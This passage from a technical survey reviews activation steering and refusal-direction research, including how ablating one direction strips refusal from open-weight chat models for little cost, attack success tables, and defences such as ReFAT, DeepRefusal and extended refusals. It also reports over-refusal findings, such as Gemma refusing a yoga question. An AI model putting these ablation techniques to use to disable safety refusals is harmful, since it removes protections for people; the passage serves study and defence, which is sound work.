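Panickssery and colleagues did not tie the behaviour to one letter, so the result is a warning about fixed labels and doesn't show that all contrastive vectors work this way. But the effects of their vectors also varied with format. When the same experimenters applied the published vectors to open questions, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy increased, as rated by judge models, but refusal did not clearly change. In multiple choice, the refusal vector had greatly increased refusal, and the sycophancy vector had moved sycophancy slightly in the wrong direction. Human ratings of 180 responses agreed closely with the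 judge models' ratings. The steering strengths differed between the two formats, so only the signs of the effects are comparable.

Raj also tested steering on free text, with a judge model scoring each behaviour from 0 to 4. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, which averaged 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when steered down, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions. A vector that has the same effect in both directions is probably disturbing the model rather than controlling the behaviour.

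### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering backfires. Suppose d raises the probability of the intended answer by 30 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on another 30. The average gain is 15 points, the same as if every prompt had gained 15 points.

Daniel Tan and colleagues documented such reversals in 2024. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites them for reversals on 30 to 50% of inputs. According to Raj, Joschka Braun and colleagues (2025) linked unreliable steering to the geometry of the contrast set and how well its two groups separate. This makes sense, because if the paired differences point in many directions, their average describes few of them well.

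Reversals do not contradict Nora Belrose's theorem that steering along d never pushes a concept the wrong way. The theorem assumes that one set of weights measures the concept on every prompt. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so the direction in activation space that most raises a given answer differs from prompt to prompt. The vector d can point partly along that direction for one prompt and partly against it for another.

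Im and Li found that, on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the intended answer, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours, by 6.6 to 53.3 points. They explain that the difference in means measures the shift from group B to group A, so adding it to activations that already resemble group A may push them outside the range the model usually produces.

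This explanation is plausible, but the figures are inconsistent. For corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), the drop was 44.4 points, but the average over all questions after steering was 85.7%. With one of the principal-component vectors, which had almost no effect with either sign, the model favoured the corrigible answer on 62% of questions, so the unsteered model probably favoured it on about as many. If the average on those questions had fallen by 44 points, the overall average would be at most about 72%. The two results may come from different steering strengths, or one of them may be wrong.

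Azizi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They define a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its answer with a chosen word, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". For a steering strength α, the change in loss is roughly

slope × α + ½ × curvature × α²

With a slope of −1 and a curvature of 1, steering at strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.5. At strength 2 the loss is unchanged from its starting value, and at strength 3 it is 1.5 higher. So a vector can point in the right direction and still do harm if the steering is too strong, and higher curvature lowers the strength at which this happens. Reversing the vector changes the sign of the slope term but not of the curvature term. This could also produce harm in both directions, as in Raj's hallucination test.

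The curvature is high along directions that the later layers amplify strongly, and the amplification varies from prompt to prompt. Azizi and colleagues estimated the 15 directions of highest curvature and subtracted d's component along them, which made up only about 1 to 5% of d's squared length. They tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four behaviours: positive sentiment, correcting misconceptions, respectful replies and refusal.

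The clearest results are for refusal in free text. Without steering, Qwen2.5 refused 78% of harmful requests. Adding d should have raised this rate but lowered it to between 36 and 44%, depending on the layer. After the subtraction, the corrected vector raised it to between 88 and 98%. Llama 3.1's refusal rate went from 62% to between 24 and 52% with d, and to about 75% with the corrected vector. The corrected vector beat d in all 25 comparisons of generated text, which covered sentiment, misconceptions and refusal. In the four refusal cases where d had the wrong sign, simply reversing it scored 23 to 38 points below the corrected vector.

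The evidence that high-curvature directions cause the reversals is weaker. Steering along them alone moved between 53 and 100% of prompts the wrong way in 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. But random vectors did the same on 60 to 86% of prompts in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates for high-curvature directions are above 86%. One would expect random vectors to move about half of prompts the wrong way. The measure seems to count any prompt on which the unwanted word ends up more likely than the wanted one, even if it was already more likely before steering.

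The estimates of d may also have been poor, since each used only 20 pairs. If we ignore any benefit from pairing, the earlier calculation gives noise about 20 units long for such an estimate, compared with 8 for 128 prompts per group. Some of the wrong signs could be sampling error, and a larger contrast set might have fixed them without any analysis of curvature. The refusal scores are also uncertain, since a count based mainly on keywords put Mistral's refusal rate without steering at 12%, while a judge model put it at 52%.

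Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also found helpful and harmful parts within a single intervention. They steered one attention component of a Llama 2 chat model, which outputs 128 numbers, on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.5% without steering and 73.7% with the better of two existing methods that steer the whole component. They then tested 32 of the 128 numbers one at a time. Changing the best one gave 74.5%, while changing some of the others reduced accuracy. Because the best was picked from 32, its advantage over steering the whole component may be partly due to chance. The harmful numbers still help to explain why steering with a whole vector can be less effective than steering with part of it.

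### Many vectors can have the same effect

In Raj's controls, random vectors of the same length as d had almost no effect on average, which is good evidence that d has an effect of its own. But the controls don't show that d is the variable the model uses for the behaviour. Adding a small vector u to the activation changes an answer's score by approximately g·u, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so the vectors that share one value of g·u fill a 4,095-dimensional space. These vectors all have about the same effect on that answer, and most of them don't resemble whatever the model computes.

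*What Does Activation Steering Control?* describes a vector built directly from the slopes of the answer letters' scores, without comparing taboo and expected behaviour. When scaled to the same length as d, this vector moved the model towards the old letters almost twice as strongly as d (0.417 against 0.215 on a probability scale), although the cosine between the two was only 0.33. Both vectors control the answer, but the stronger one isn't the model's concept of a social norm.

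Steering can also push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces, where the later layers may respond in ways that play no part in the model's normal behaviour. An auditor who steers a model can therefore learn that it is capable of a behaviour without learning what usually triggers it. To test whether the unsteered model relies on d, one instead removes d and checks whether the behaviour disappears.

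## Ablation experiments on refusal

The best-known ablation experiment on language models also made contrastive estimators a security problem. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found that removing this one direction from each model largely stopped it from refusing. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), whose developers had trained them to refuse in different ways.

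### Two tests of one direction

Arditi and colleagues first tested whether refusal depends on d. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After ablation of d, they refused far fewer, and many of their answers were unsafe. The researchers scored each answer twice, once by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text. The second score is necessary because a garbled answer contains no apology but isn't harmful.

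For the second test, they added d to the activations on 100 harmless requests, which the intact models usually answered. With d added, the models refused these too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that d is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, a causal claim that a probe alone could not support. But "necessary" seems too strong given their own results on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. The system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer puts before each conversation.

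| Model | Intact, with system prompt | Ablated, with system prompt | Ablated, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Someone who has the model's files can leave out the system prompt, so the last column is the better measure of the risk. But the table has no figures for the intact models without the prompt, so for Llama 2 we can't tell how much of the success comes from ablation rather than from dropping the prompt.

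The middle column is more informative about the mechanism. Ablation removes d at every layer and every token, so a system prompt could not restore refusal if refusal depended entirely on d. But with a system prompt, the ablated 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests. Some of its other answers may have been evasive rather than refusals, but the system prompt probably triggers refusal in a way that doesn't depend on d.

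An ablation might also stop refusals by damaging the model, so Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests. In the largest model of each family, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points, and accuracy on arithmetic word problems by between −0.7 and +1.5. Accuracy fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, so the test may overlap with what the models had learned to refuse.

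Random directions provide another control. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, random ablations raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%, so in very small models much of the apparent effect of an ablation can come from damage to the model.

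Some evidence also suggests that an unaltered model uses d. Arditi and colleagues measured how far activations in Qwen 1.8B lie along d at the end of a prompt. The value was high for harmful requests and stayed high when they appended random text. When they appended a suffix that defeats refusal, the value fell to about the level of harmless requests. They didn't edit any activations, so the usual worry about pushing a model into unnatural states doesn't apply. But they tested only one suffix, on the smallest of the 13 models.

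The security implications come mostly from the method's low cost. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. Unlike earlier methods, this one needs no further training or examples of harmful answers.

### Where zero lies

In a real model, zero along d need not be where harmless requests lie, so Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, describe refusal with an offset, a constant that sets the neutral point. Their edit is

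h ← h − d̂(d̂·(h − m)) + αd

where m is the average activation on harmless requests. With α = 0, the edit moves every activation to the harmless average along d, and with α = 1 to the harmful average. These two requirements also fix the length of the added vector. It must be the full difference in means, because that is the distance between the averages.

Suppose activations along d̂ average 10 for harmless requests and 14 for harmful ones. Moving harmful requests to the harmless average means subtracting 4 on average. Ablation subtracts 14 on average, because it sets the component along d̂ to 0. This is 10 units below the harmless average, in a region that the model may never normally use. If the averages were 0 and 4, ablation and the affine edit with α = 0 would be identical.

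Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten open-weight models. Steering Llama 3 8B with d made it refuse harmless requests, but it still refused harmful ones when no vector was added, so its behaviour depended on the prompt as well as on α. Under the affine edit, its behaviour depended mostly on α, although it responded to the two kinds of prompt in almost the same way only when α was somewhat below 0 or above 1. In Hermes Eagle, a recurrent network that carries a running memory through the text instead of using attention, plain ablation produced a jumble of numbers and word fragments, but the affine edit produced fluent, compliant text.

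The offset clearly mattered in Hermes Eagle, but the evidence for transformers is weaker. Most of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues ablated kept their abilities, so zero was probably close enough to the harmless average in them. The better control in Llama 3 is also inconclusive, because ablating d and then adding it back at a chosen strength would also remove much of the dependence on the prompt.

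In preliminary trials, LEACE gave no better control than ablation, and in many cases worse. This may be because LEACE equalises the group averages but leaves much of the individual variation along d, which can still influence whether the model refuses.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions by their effect on the model instead of by averaging activations, and found many that control refusal. These directions form cones. In a two-dimensional cone, every vector has the form

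λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are at right angles and neither λ is negative. The cone therefore contains b₁, b₂ and every direction between them. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 vectors from each cone and measured the attack success rate when they ablated them. They report cones of up to five dimensions across all the models they tested.

This looks like strong evidence against a single refusal axis. The squared cosines between such an axis and five mutually perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so on average each direction could remove at most 20% of the refusal signal.

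But that calculation leaves out the rest of the activation. Suppose an activation has a coordinate of 4 on the refusal axis and 20 on a second axis, where all prompts have the same value. The direction (0.3, 0.95) has a cosine of only 0.3 with the refusal axis. Ablating it still lowers the refusal coordinate by about 6, from 4 to −2, because the large second coordinate gives the activation a large projection onto that direction. The offset that Marshall and colleagues describe could therefore make several perpendicular directions effective in a model with only one refusal axis.

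Wollschläger and colleagues also show that orthogonal directions need not be independent under intervention. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they argue that identifying distinct mechanisms also requires accounting for nonlinear effects.

Ablating several directions can remove more refusal than ablating one. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablating the difference in means raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 7B from 1% to 65%. Ablating five directions found by the cone method raised it to 72%, and ablating five found by the paper's own method raised it to 96%. On Qwen3 1.7B the rates were 80%, 79% and 94%, but random ablations also had a large effect on that model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need to remove several directions even if refusal is represented in several dimensions.

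Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories covered harmful requests, such as hate speech. Others covered requests that lacked necessary information, needed abilities the model doesn't have, or treated the model as a person. One covered harmless requests that sound harmful. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the categories' directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Each direction came from only 32 prompts per group, so noise will have lowered these cosines, but it doesn't explain why the safety categories clustered together.

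Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every direction raised both rates to between 92 and 100%. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. Some produced moral objections, while others produced short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model is not human.

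At these strengths Gemma refused almost everything, which would hide most differences between directions. The better evidence is that the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal was also similar across directions at lower strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which had no visible effect on either rate, leaving both at about 50%.

Ablation gave different results. Removing one category's direction turned between 0 and 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts into answers, between 14 and 39% of Llama 3's and between 1 and 74% of Qwen's. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned far more of them into answers: 81%, 70% and 87% respectively. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so for removing refusal, this result supports the original claim more than the paper's title suggests.

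A simple model accounts for both findings. In it, each category's direction is the sum of a shared core and a part of its own, and the core and these separate parts are all equally long and at right angles to one another. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5, close to the typical value in Gemma. Ablating one category's direction removes half of the core. Averaging all 11 directions shrinks the separate parts relative to the core, so the average has a cosine of 0.96 with the core, and ablating it removes 92% of the core. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders, in which a small set of features was shared across categories and many others belonged to particular styles or subjects.

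Their ablation results are not entirely consistent. They report that ablating a safety direction made refusals collapse in the safety categories and left refusal rates of about 30 to 50% in others. But ablating their main safety direction turned only 2 to 14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Arditi and colleagues found much larger effects with a bigger and more varied contrast set.

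Labunets defines a refusal subspace centred on d that extends along the directions in which individual harmful prompts differ from their average. The subspace can capture several kinds of refusal, but harmful prompts also differ in topic and length, so its size doesn't show how many refusal mechanisms there are.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts could represent how harmful a request is or the model's decision to refuse it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The reply about yoga doesn't show which it represents, because a model that has begun to refuse has to give some reason.

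According to *Minionese*, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens that follow it, and showed by intervention that the two directions represent separable mechanisms. The harmfulness signal could persist even when a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing.

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, two earlier results that seem to disagree could both be correct. *Representation Engineering* reported that adversarial suffixes hardly alter a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that such a suffix strongly suppressed d. Arditi and colleagues read their activations after the instruction, in the region where Zhao and colleagues located refusal.

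Some of the disagreement about the number of directions arises because the papers test different interventions. Joad and colleagues' claim of one control knob concerns adding vectors, while the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues also concern ablation. The papers still conflict over what the separate directions do. Wollschläger and colleagues count a direction as successful when ablating it alone suppresses refusal. Such directions behave more like steps that refusal requires than like independent routes to it, since removing one independent route should leave the others working. Zhao and colleagues' two signals may be two such steps. But required steps can't fully explain the results, because Joad and colleagues' mixed direction left 13 to 30% of the refusals in place, and Llama 2 could still resist harmful requests when it had a system prompt.

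### How the contrast set shapes the direction

Whether d mostly measures harmfulness or refusal depends on how the analyst sorts the prompts. Let x be the average change in the activation when a request is harmful and y the average change when the model refuses, and suppose the two add. Joad and colleagues contrasted refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, which gives x + y, and x and y can't be separated using that vector alone.

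*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) groups prompts by what the model did, comparing those it refused with those it did not. If a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, this changes nothing, because the groups are the same. The two ways of sorting differ only where the model makes mistakes. Say it refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. Then sorting by label gives

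d = x + 0.7y

and sorting by behaviour gives

d = 0.71x + y

so even the second version is still largely about harm. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered would leave y alone. But the requests that slip through may differ in other ways, for example by being more politely worded, and those differences would enter d.

The form of the answer also matters. The refusal vector that Panickssery and colleagues computed from multiple-choice answers had no clear effect on free text. In a small test on one 2-billion-parameter model, Petrov (2026) found that matching the topics of the two groups of prompts yielded no usable direction (*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*).

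### Harm that arises only from a combination

In some cases, neither part of a request is harmful on its own, and a safe model has to infer the danger from the combination. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, studied models that receive both an image and text. In one of their examples, a user who feels very cold asks for the warmest spot to put their hands in, and the photograph shows an open fire.

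They first trained two models to do this. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B originally gave safe answers to 26.3% of the items in SIUO, a benchmark of 167 such combinations. Fine-tuning on 1,420 synthetic examples, half refusals and half ordinary answers about the same photographs, raised this to 69.5%. The fine-tuned model also refused 7.0% of harmless requests on another benchmark. The refusal behaviour in these experiments is therefore new and narrow, and may differ from the refusal that developers build into released models.

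For each item, Lee and colleagues made four kinds of input by keeping or replacing the image and the text. Only the original combination, which formed group A, is harmful. The other three kinds formed group B. The team computed directions with nine standard estimators, ablated them and judged the model's answers to 80 harmful combinations. Before ablation, the model had answered 76.2% of these safely. Detection is the chance that a harmful combination scores higher than an input from group B. The last column gives the change in safe answers in percentage points, counting only coherent answers.

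| Estimator | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Coherent answers | Change in safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.68 | 95.4% | −10.5 |
| Whitened difference | 1.00 | 99.5% | −2.5 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 1.00 | 99.3% | −2.5 |
| Mean of paired differences | 0.83 | 99.6% | −5.0 |
| Linear discriminant | 1.00 | 98.9% | −6.2 |
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 98.8% | −7.5 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 99.1% | −11.7 |
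| Principal components of the activations | 0.80 | 89.8% | −24.1 |
| Directions from LEACE | 0.87 | 5.5% | −26.3 |
| Principal components of paired differences | 0.81 | 40.4% | −45 |

The estimators that detected the harmful combinations perfectly had less effect on refusal than random directions. The difference in means had about the same effect as random directions. The three estimators with larger effects also damaged the model, and the figure for LEACE is based on about four coherent answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that recognising this kind of harm and refusing it are separate in the model.

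Iterative nullspace projection should have been a demanding test. It trains a linear classifier, removes the direction the classifier uses, and then does the same with what remains. Lee and colleagues removed four directions this way and say that the label is then no longer linearly recoverable. That is doubtful, because they fitted the directions on 498 inputs, each represented by 3,584 numbers. With so many more dimensions than inputs, some linear classifier can almost always separate the groups perfectly, even after four directions are removed.

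A more basic explanation for the small effects is that activations hardly vary along the directions that detect best, so removing one changes little. Whitening favours such directions. Lee and colleagues report that the amount of variation along a direction predicts the effect of ablating it better than its detection performance does.

The reported error margins also understate the noise in the measurements. In this design, the mean of the paired differences and the difference in means are the same vector, so ablating them should have the same effect. But the reported changes are −5.0 and −11.7 points, a gap larger than most of the differences between estimators. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the second model, the five smallest changes are identical to Qwen's to the decimal, which may be a copying error. For two groups, everything LEACE removes lies along the difference in means, so the collapse under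 LEACE probably came from extra directions that Lee and colleagues ablated along with it.

Pooling the three harmless kinds of input also contaminates the estimate. Let τ be the effect of the original image on the activation, ρ the effect of the original text and ξ the additional effect of having both. The harmful combination then has the average h₀ + τ + ρ + ξ. Each item has five harmless counterparts: two that keep the image, two that keep the text and one that keeps neither. Their average is h₀ + 0.4τ + 0.4ρ, so

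d = ξ + 0.6(τ + ρ)

Only ξ is specific to the combination. Suppose τ and ρ were each 5 units long, ξ were 2 units long, and all three were at right angles to each other. Then d would have a cosine of 0.43 with ξ, and ablating d would remove only 18% of ξ.

A difference in differences removes the unwanted terms. One subtracts the activations for the two half-changed inputs from the activation for the harmful one and adds back the activation for the input with neither part:

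(h₀ + τ + ρ + ξ) − (h₀ + τ) − (h₀ + ρ) + h₀ = ξ

Lee and colleagues define this estimator but report no ablation result for it. Without that result, we can't rule out that the pooled estimators failed because they measured the wrong thing. The claim that recognition and refusal are separate needs this ablation.

They also applied the same four-way contrast to how the model's preference for refusing over complying responds to small changes in its activations. Steering along the resulting direction lowered the share of safe answers to 18.7% in Qwen and 23.8% in LLaVA, and over 99% of the answers were coherent. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the 64.7 points they report for Qwen implies a starting rate of more than 83%, which is higher than either rate they report for that model.

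The comparison is also uneven, because they ablated the nine standard estimates but steered with the new direction at a tuned strength. Steering with the difference in means might have worked better than ablating it. Steering with the new direction also made the model less safe on openly harmful text requests, which suggests the two kinds of refusal share at least part of their mechanism.

### Why a successful edit does not locate a behaviour

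*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests whether changing a behaviour by editing part of a model is evidence that the behaviour resides in that part. It studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an early chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method that edits attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. The method uses probes to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024, that best distinguish true from false answers, then steers those heads with a difference in means.

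Steering the chosen heads made the answers more truthful and informative than steering 16 random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ over 16 random draws). By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference in means with the best edit they could find for each set of heads, trained on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as tuning the whole model, but so did editing many of the random sets. The random heads had looked unimportant only because the first kind of edit worked poorly on them. For five of 24 heads picked at random, editing just one head matched tuning the whole model, and none of those five had stood out in the probes.

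All heads add their output to the same residual stream, so a well-chosen change at one of them can lead later layers to produce truthful answers, even if that head doesn't normally contribute to truthfulness. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be somewhat connected to the model's knowledge, but Wang and Veitch don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

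Their experiment concerned one behaviour in one model, but the refusal results show a similar pattern, with directions in place of heads. Ablating random directions did nothing to refusal in Qwen3 8B and 14B, but when Wollschläger and colleagues searched for effective directions, they found others besides the difference in means that also suppress refusal. Ablation is not necessarily safer evidence than an optimised edit, even though it only takes something away, because removing one direction can push an activation a long way along another, as the example with the large second component showed. A successful ablation therefore shows that refusal can be switched off through d, but it does not show that the model computes refusal there, and a defence that protects only d may leave other directions open to attack.

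## Training refusal to survive ablation

If an attacker can switch refusal off by removing one direction, a defender can retrain the model to refuse without it. The defender assumes that the attacker's difference in means d finds refusal, and tries to make removing d harmless rather than interfere with how the attacker calculates it.

### Removing the direction during training

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced a method they call ReFAT. It is a form of adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacks until it withstands them. Practising on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) is slow, because each one takes a long search. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak all shifted activations against the refusal direction, and that restoring the lost component made most of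 the jailbreaks fail. Ablation could therefore stand in for all four during training, which goes as follows:

1. Every four training steps, sample 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and compute d at each layer of the model as it currently is.
2. Run the model on harmful requests, ablating d in some passes and leaving the activations intact in others.
3. Adjust the weights so that a refusal becomes more likely in both cases.
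4. On harmless requests, ablate nothing and train the model to give a helpful answer.

The first step has to be repeated because training changes the activations, so an earlier estimate of d may no longer match refusal. The finished model runs without ablation.

After this training, the attack success rate of ablation fell from 53.3% to 10.4% in Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. Training on the same refusals without ablation lowered the rates to 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%. So most of the reduction in Llama and Mistral came from using ablation during training, but about two-thirds of the reduction in Gemma came from the extra refusal training alone. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, changed by less than a point. Mistral answered 88.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 92.4%, and the other two models' rates hardly changed.

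Yu and colleagues also argue that removing d is close to the worst thing an attacker can do to the activations. As evidence, they report that d did more damage than nearly all of 99 random vectors when they used directions from the last few layers. But this is weak evidence, because random vectors barely affect refusal. The main text also doesn't specify whether the final attack used a direction from the original model or the retrained one, and later work showed that this matters a good deal. Some jailbreaks still worked, notably ones that led the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to having computed d from instructions in standard English.

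### Removing it at random

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, a fine-tuning method that ablates a single direction computed once, on the original model. The method selects layers at random, then selects tokens at random within each of those layers. With both probabilities at 0.5, it ablates the direction at about a quarter of all layer and token combinations, in a pattern that keeps changing. The model therefore has to rebuild its refusal no matter where the direction is missing. Some training examples also start the model's reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which it must still refuse. This prepares the model for prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the start of its reply.

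Xie and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B with different ablation probabilities and attacked each version twice, once with the original model's direction and once with a direction computed on the retrained model. All figures are percentages.

| Ablation probability | Attack success, original direction | Attack success, new direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
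| 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

A defender who tested the 0.3 version only with the original direction would have thought it fairly safe, when a new estimate still broke it almost three times out of four. At 0.5 both attacks nearly always fail, but raising the probability further makes the model refuse up to half of the harmless requests in the test. These came from two collections chosen to provoke over-refusal, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. Xie and colleagues settled on 0.5. (Their main results give 0.2% instead of 3.3% for the new direction at this setting, probably from a separate run.)

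The chosen version of Llama 3 lost 0.2 points on MMLU and 3 points on arithmetic problems. Its conversation rating fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, and the ratings of the other three models in the study also fell. Plain refusal training lowered these ratings too, so the ablation didn't cause all of the loss.

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. They found the recomputed directions unstable, and ablating a newly estimated direction broke the resulting model's refusal 75.8% of the time. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' results. However, prefilling also succeeded against the same model 76.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% for standard DeepRefusal, so something else may have gone wrong in that run. The baseline for the unmodified Llama 3 8B also differs, at 92.5% in this study and 53.3% in Yu and colleagues' study, so the two studies'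 figures aren't directly comparable.

### Removing every direction found so far

A model trained to refuse with only one direction removed at a time can return to using an earlier one. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by training in rounds. In each round, they look for a direction whose removal disables refusal, add it to a list, and train the model to refuse with every listed direction removed. Like Wollschläger and colleagues, they find each direction by optimising its effect on the model rather than by averaging. They also train the model to stay close to its original output on harmless requests.

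Ablating the difference in means made four original models comply with 60 to 92% of harmful requests, but with at most 1.5% after ten rounds of training. Coalson and Hong then ablated all ten listed directions together in the trained Llama 3 8B, and compliance rose only from 0 to 1%. In a version trained by removing only the latest direction in each round, the same test raised compliance to 97%. This is good evidence that removing the whole list in each round matters.

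It is weaker evidence that the model now has many independent routes to refusal, because the model was trained to refuse without those ten directions. A direction that was not on the list, apparently optimised on the finished model, succeeded 17.0% of the time. The last five listed directions were also almost absent from the model's activations on both harmful and harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that in the later rounds refusal may have moved into nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't capture.

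The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Coalson and Hong report that the trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, but that figure averages ordinary instructions with requests from XSTest. On XSTest alone, average compliance fell from 92% to 80%, and in Llama 2 7B it fell from 72% to 46%.

### Broader hardening

Two other methods target harmful output in general and do not use a refusal direction. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2024), trains the model so that internal states that would lead to a harmful answer lead to nonsense instead. This can protect a model that has stopped refusing, but Xie and colleagues point out that users get gibberish where a clear refusal would be more useful. Latent adversarial training searches for the change to the activations most likely to make the model produce a harmful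 answer, then trains the model to resist it. ReFAT replaces this search with the removal of d, which Yu and colleagues estimate takes about a tenth of the computation. The broader search does not guarantee protection against ablation, which still succeeded 91% of the time in Xie and colleagues' tests on a Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training.

### Longer refusals

Developers can also change how the model refuses, without ablating anything during training. Ordinary refusals are short and look alike. Llama 2 begins many of them with "I cannot provide". In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then explains why the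 request is unethical. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, aiming to spread the refusal signal over several dimensions of the activations and make it harder to isolate and remove.

Ablation cut the original models' refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points, to as low as 13.63%. The retrained models refused every harmful request before ablation and more than 90% afterwards, even though the attack used directions computed on the retrained models.

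| Model | Refusals after ablation, original | Refusals after ablation, retrained | MMLU of retrained model, before and after ablation | Coherent answers, retrained and ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7 | 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1 | 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 96.2 |

The retraining itself lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The larger losses in the table appear only after ablation, so they mostly affect the attacker, who ends up with a worse model that still refuses. The original models stayed fully coherent when ablated and lost at most 1.6 points.

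The refusal rates are probably slightly too high. The judge model sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so it could have counted an ablated model's answer as safe if it gave only the neutral overview and never declined. A second classifier scored the smallest model at 89.3% instead of 96.7%. Abu Shairah and colleagues also report no test of over-refusal, which is a serious gap for models that refuse 100% of harmful requests.

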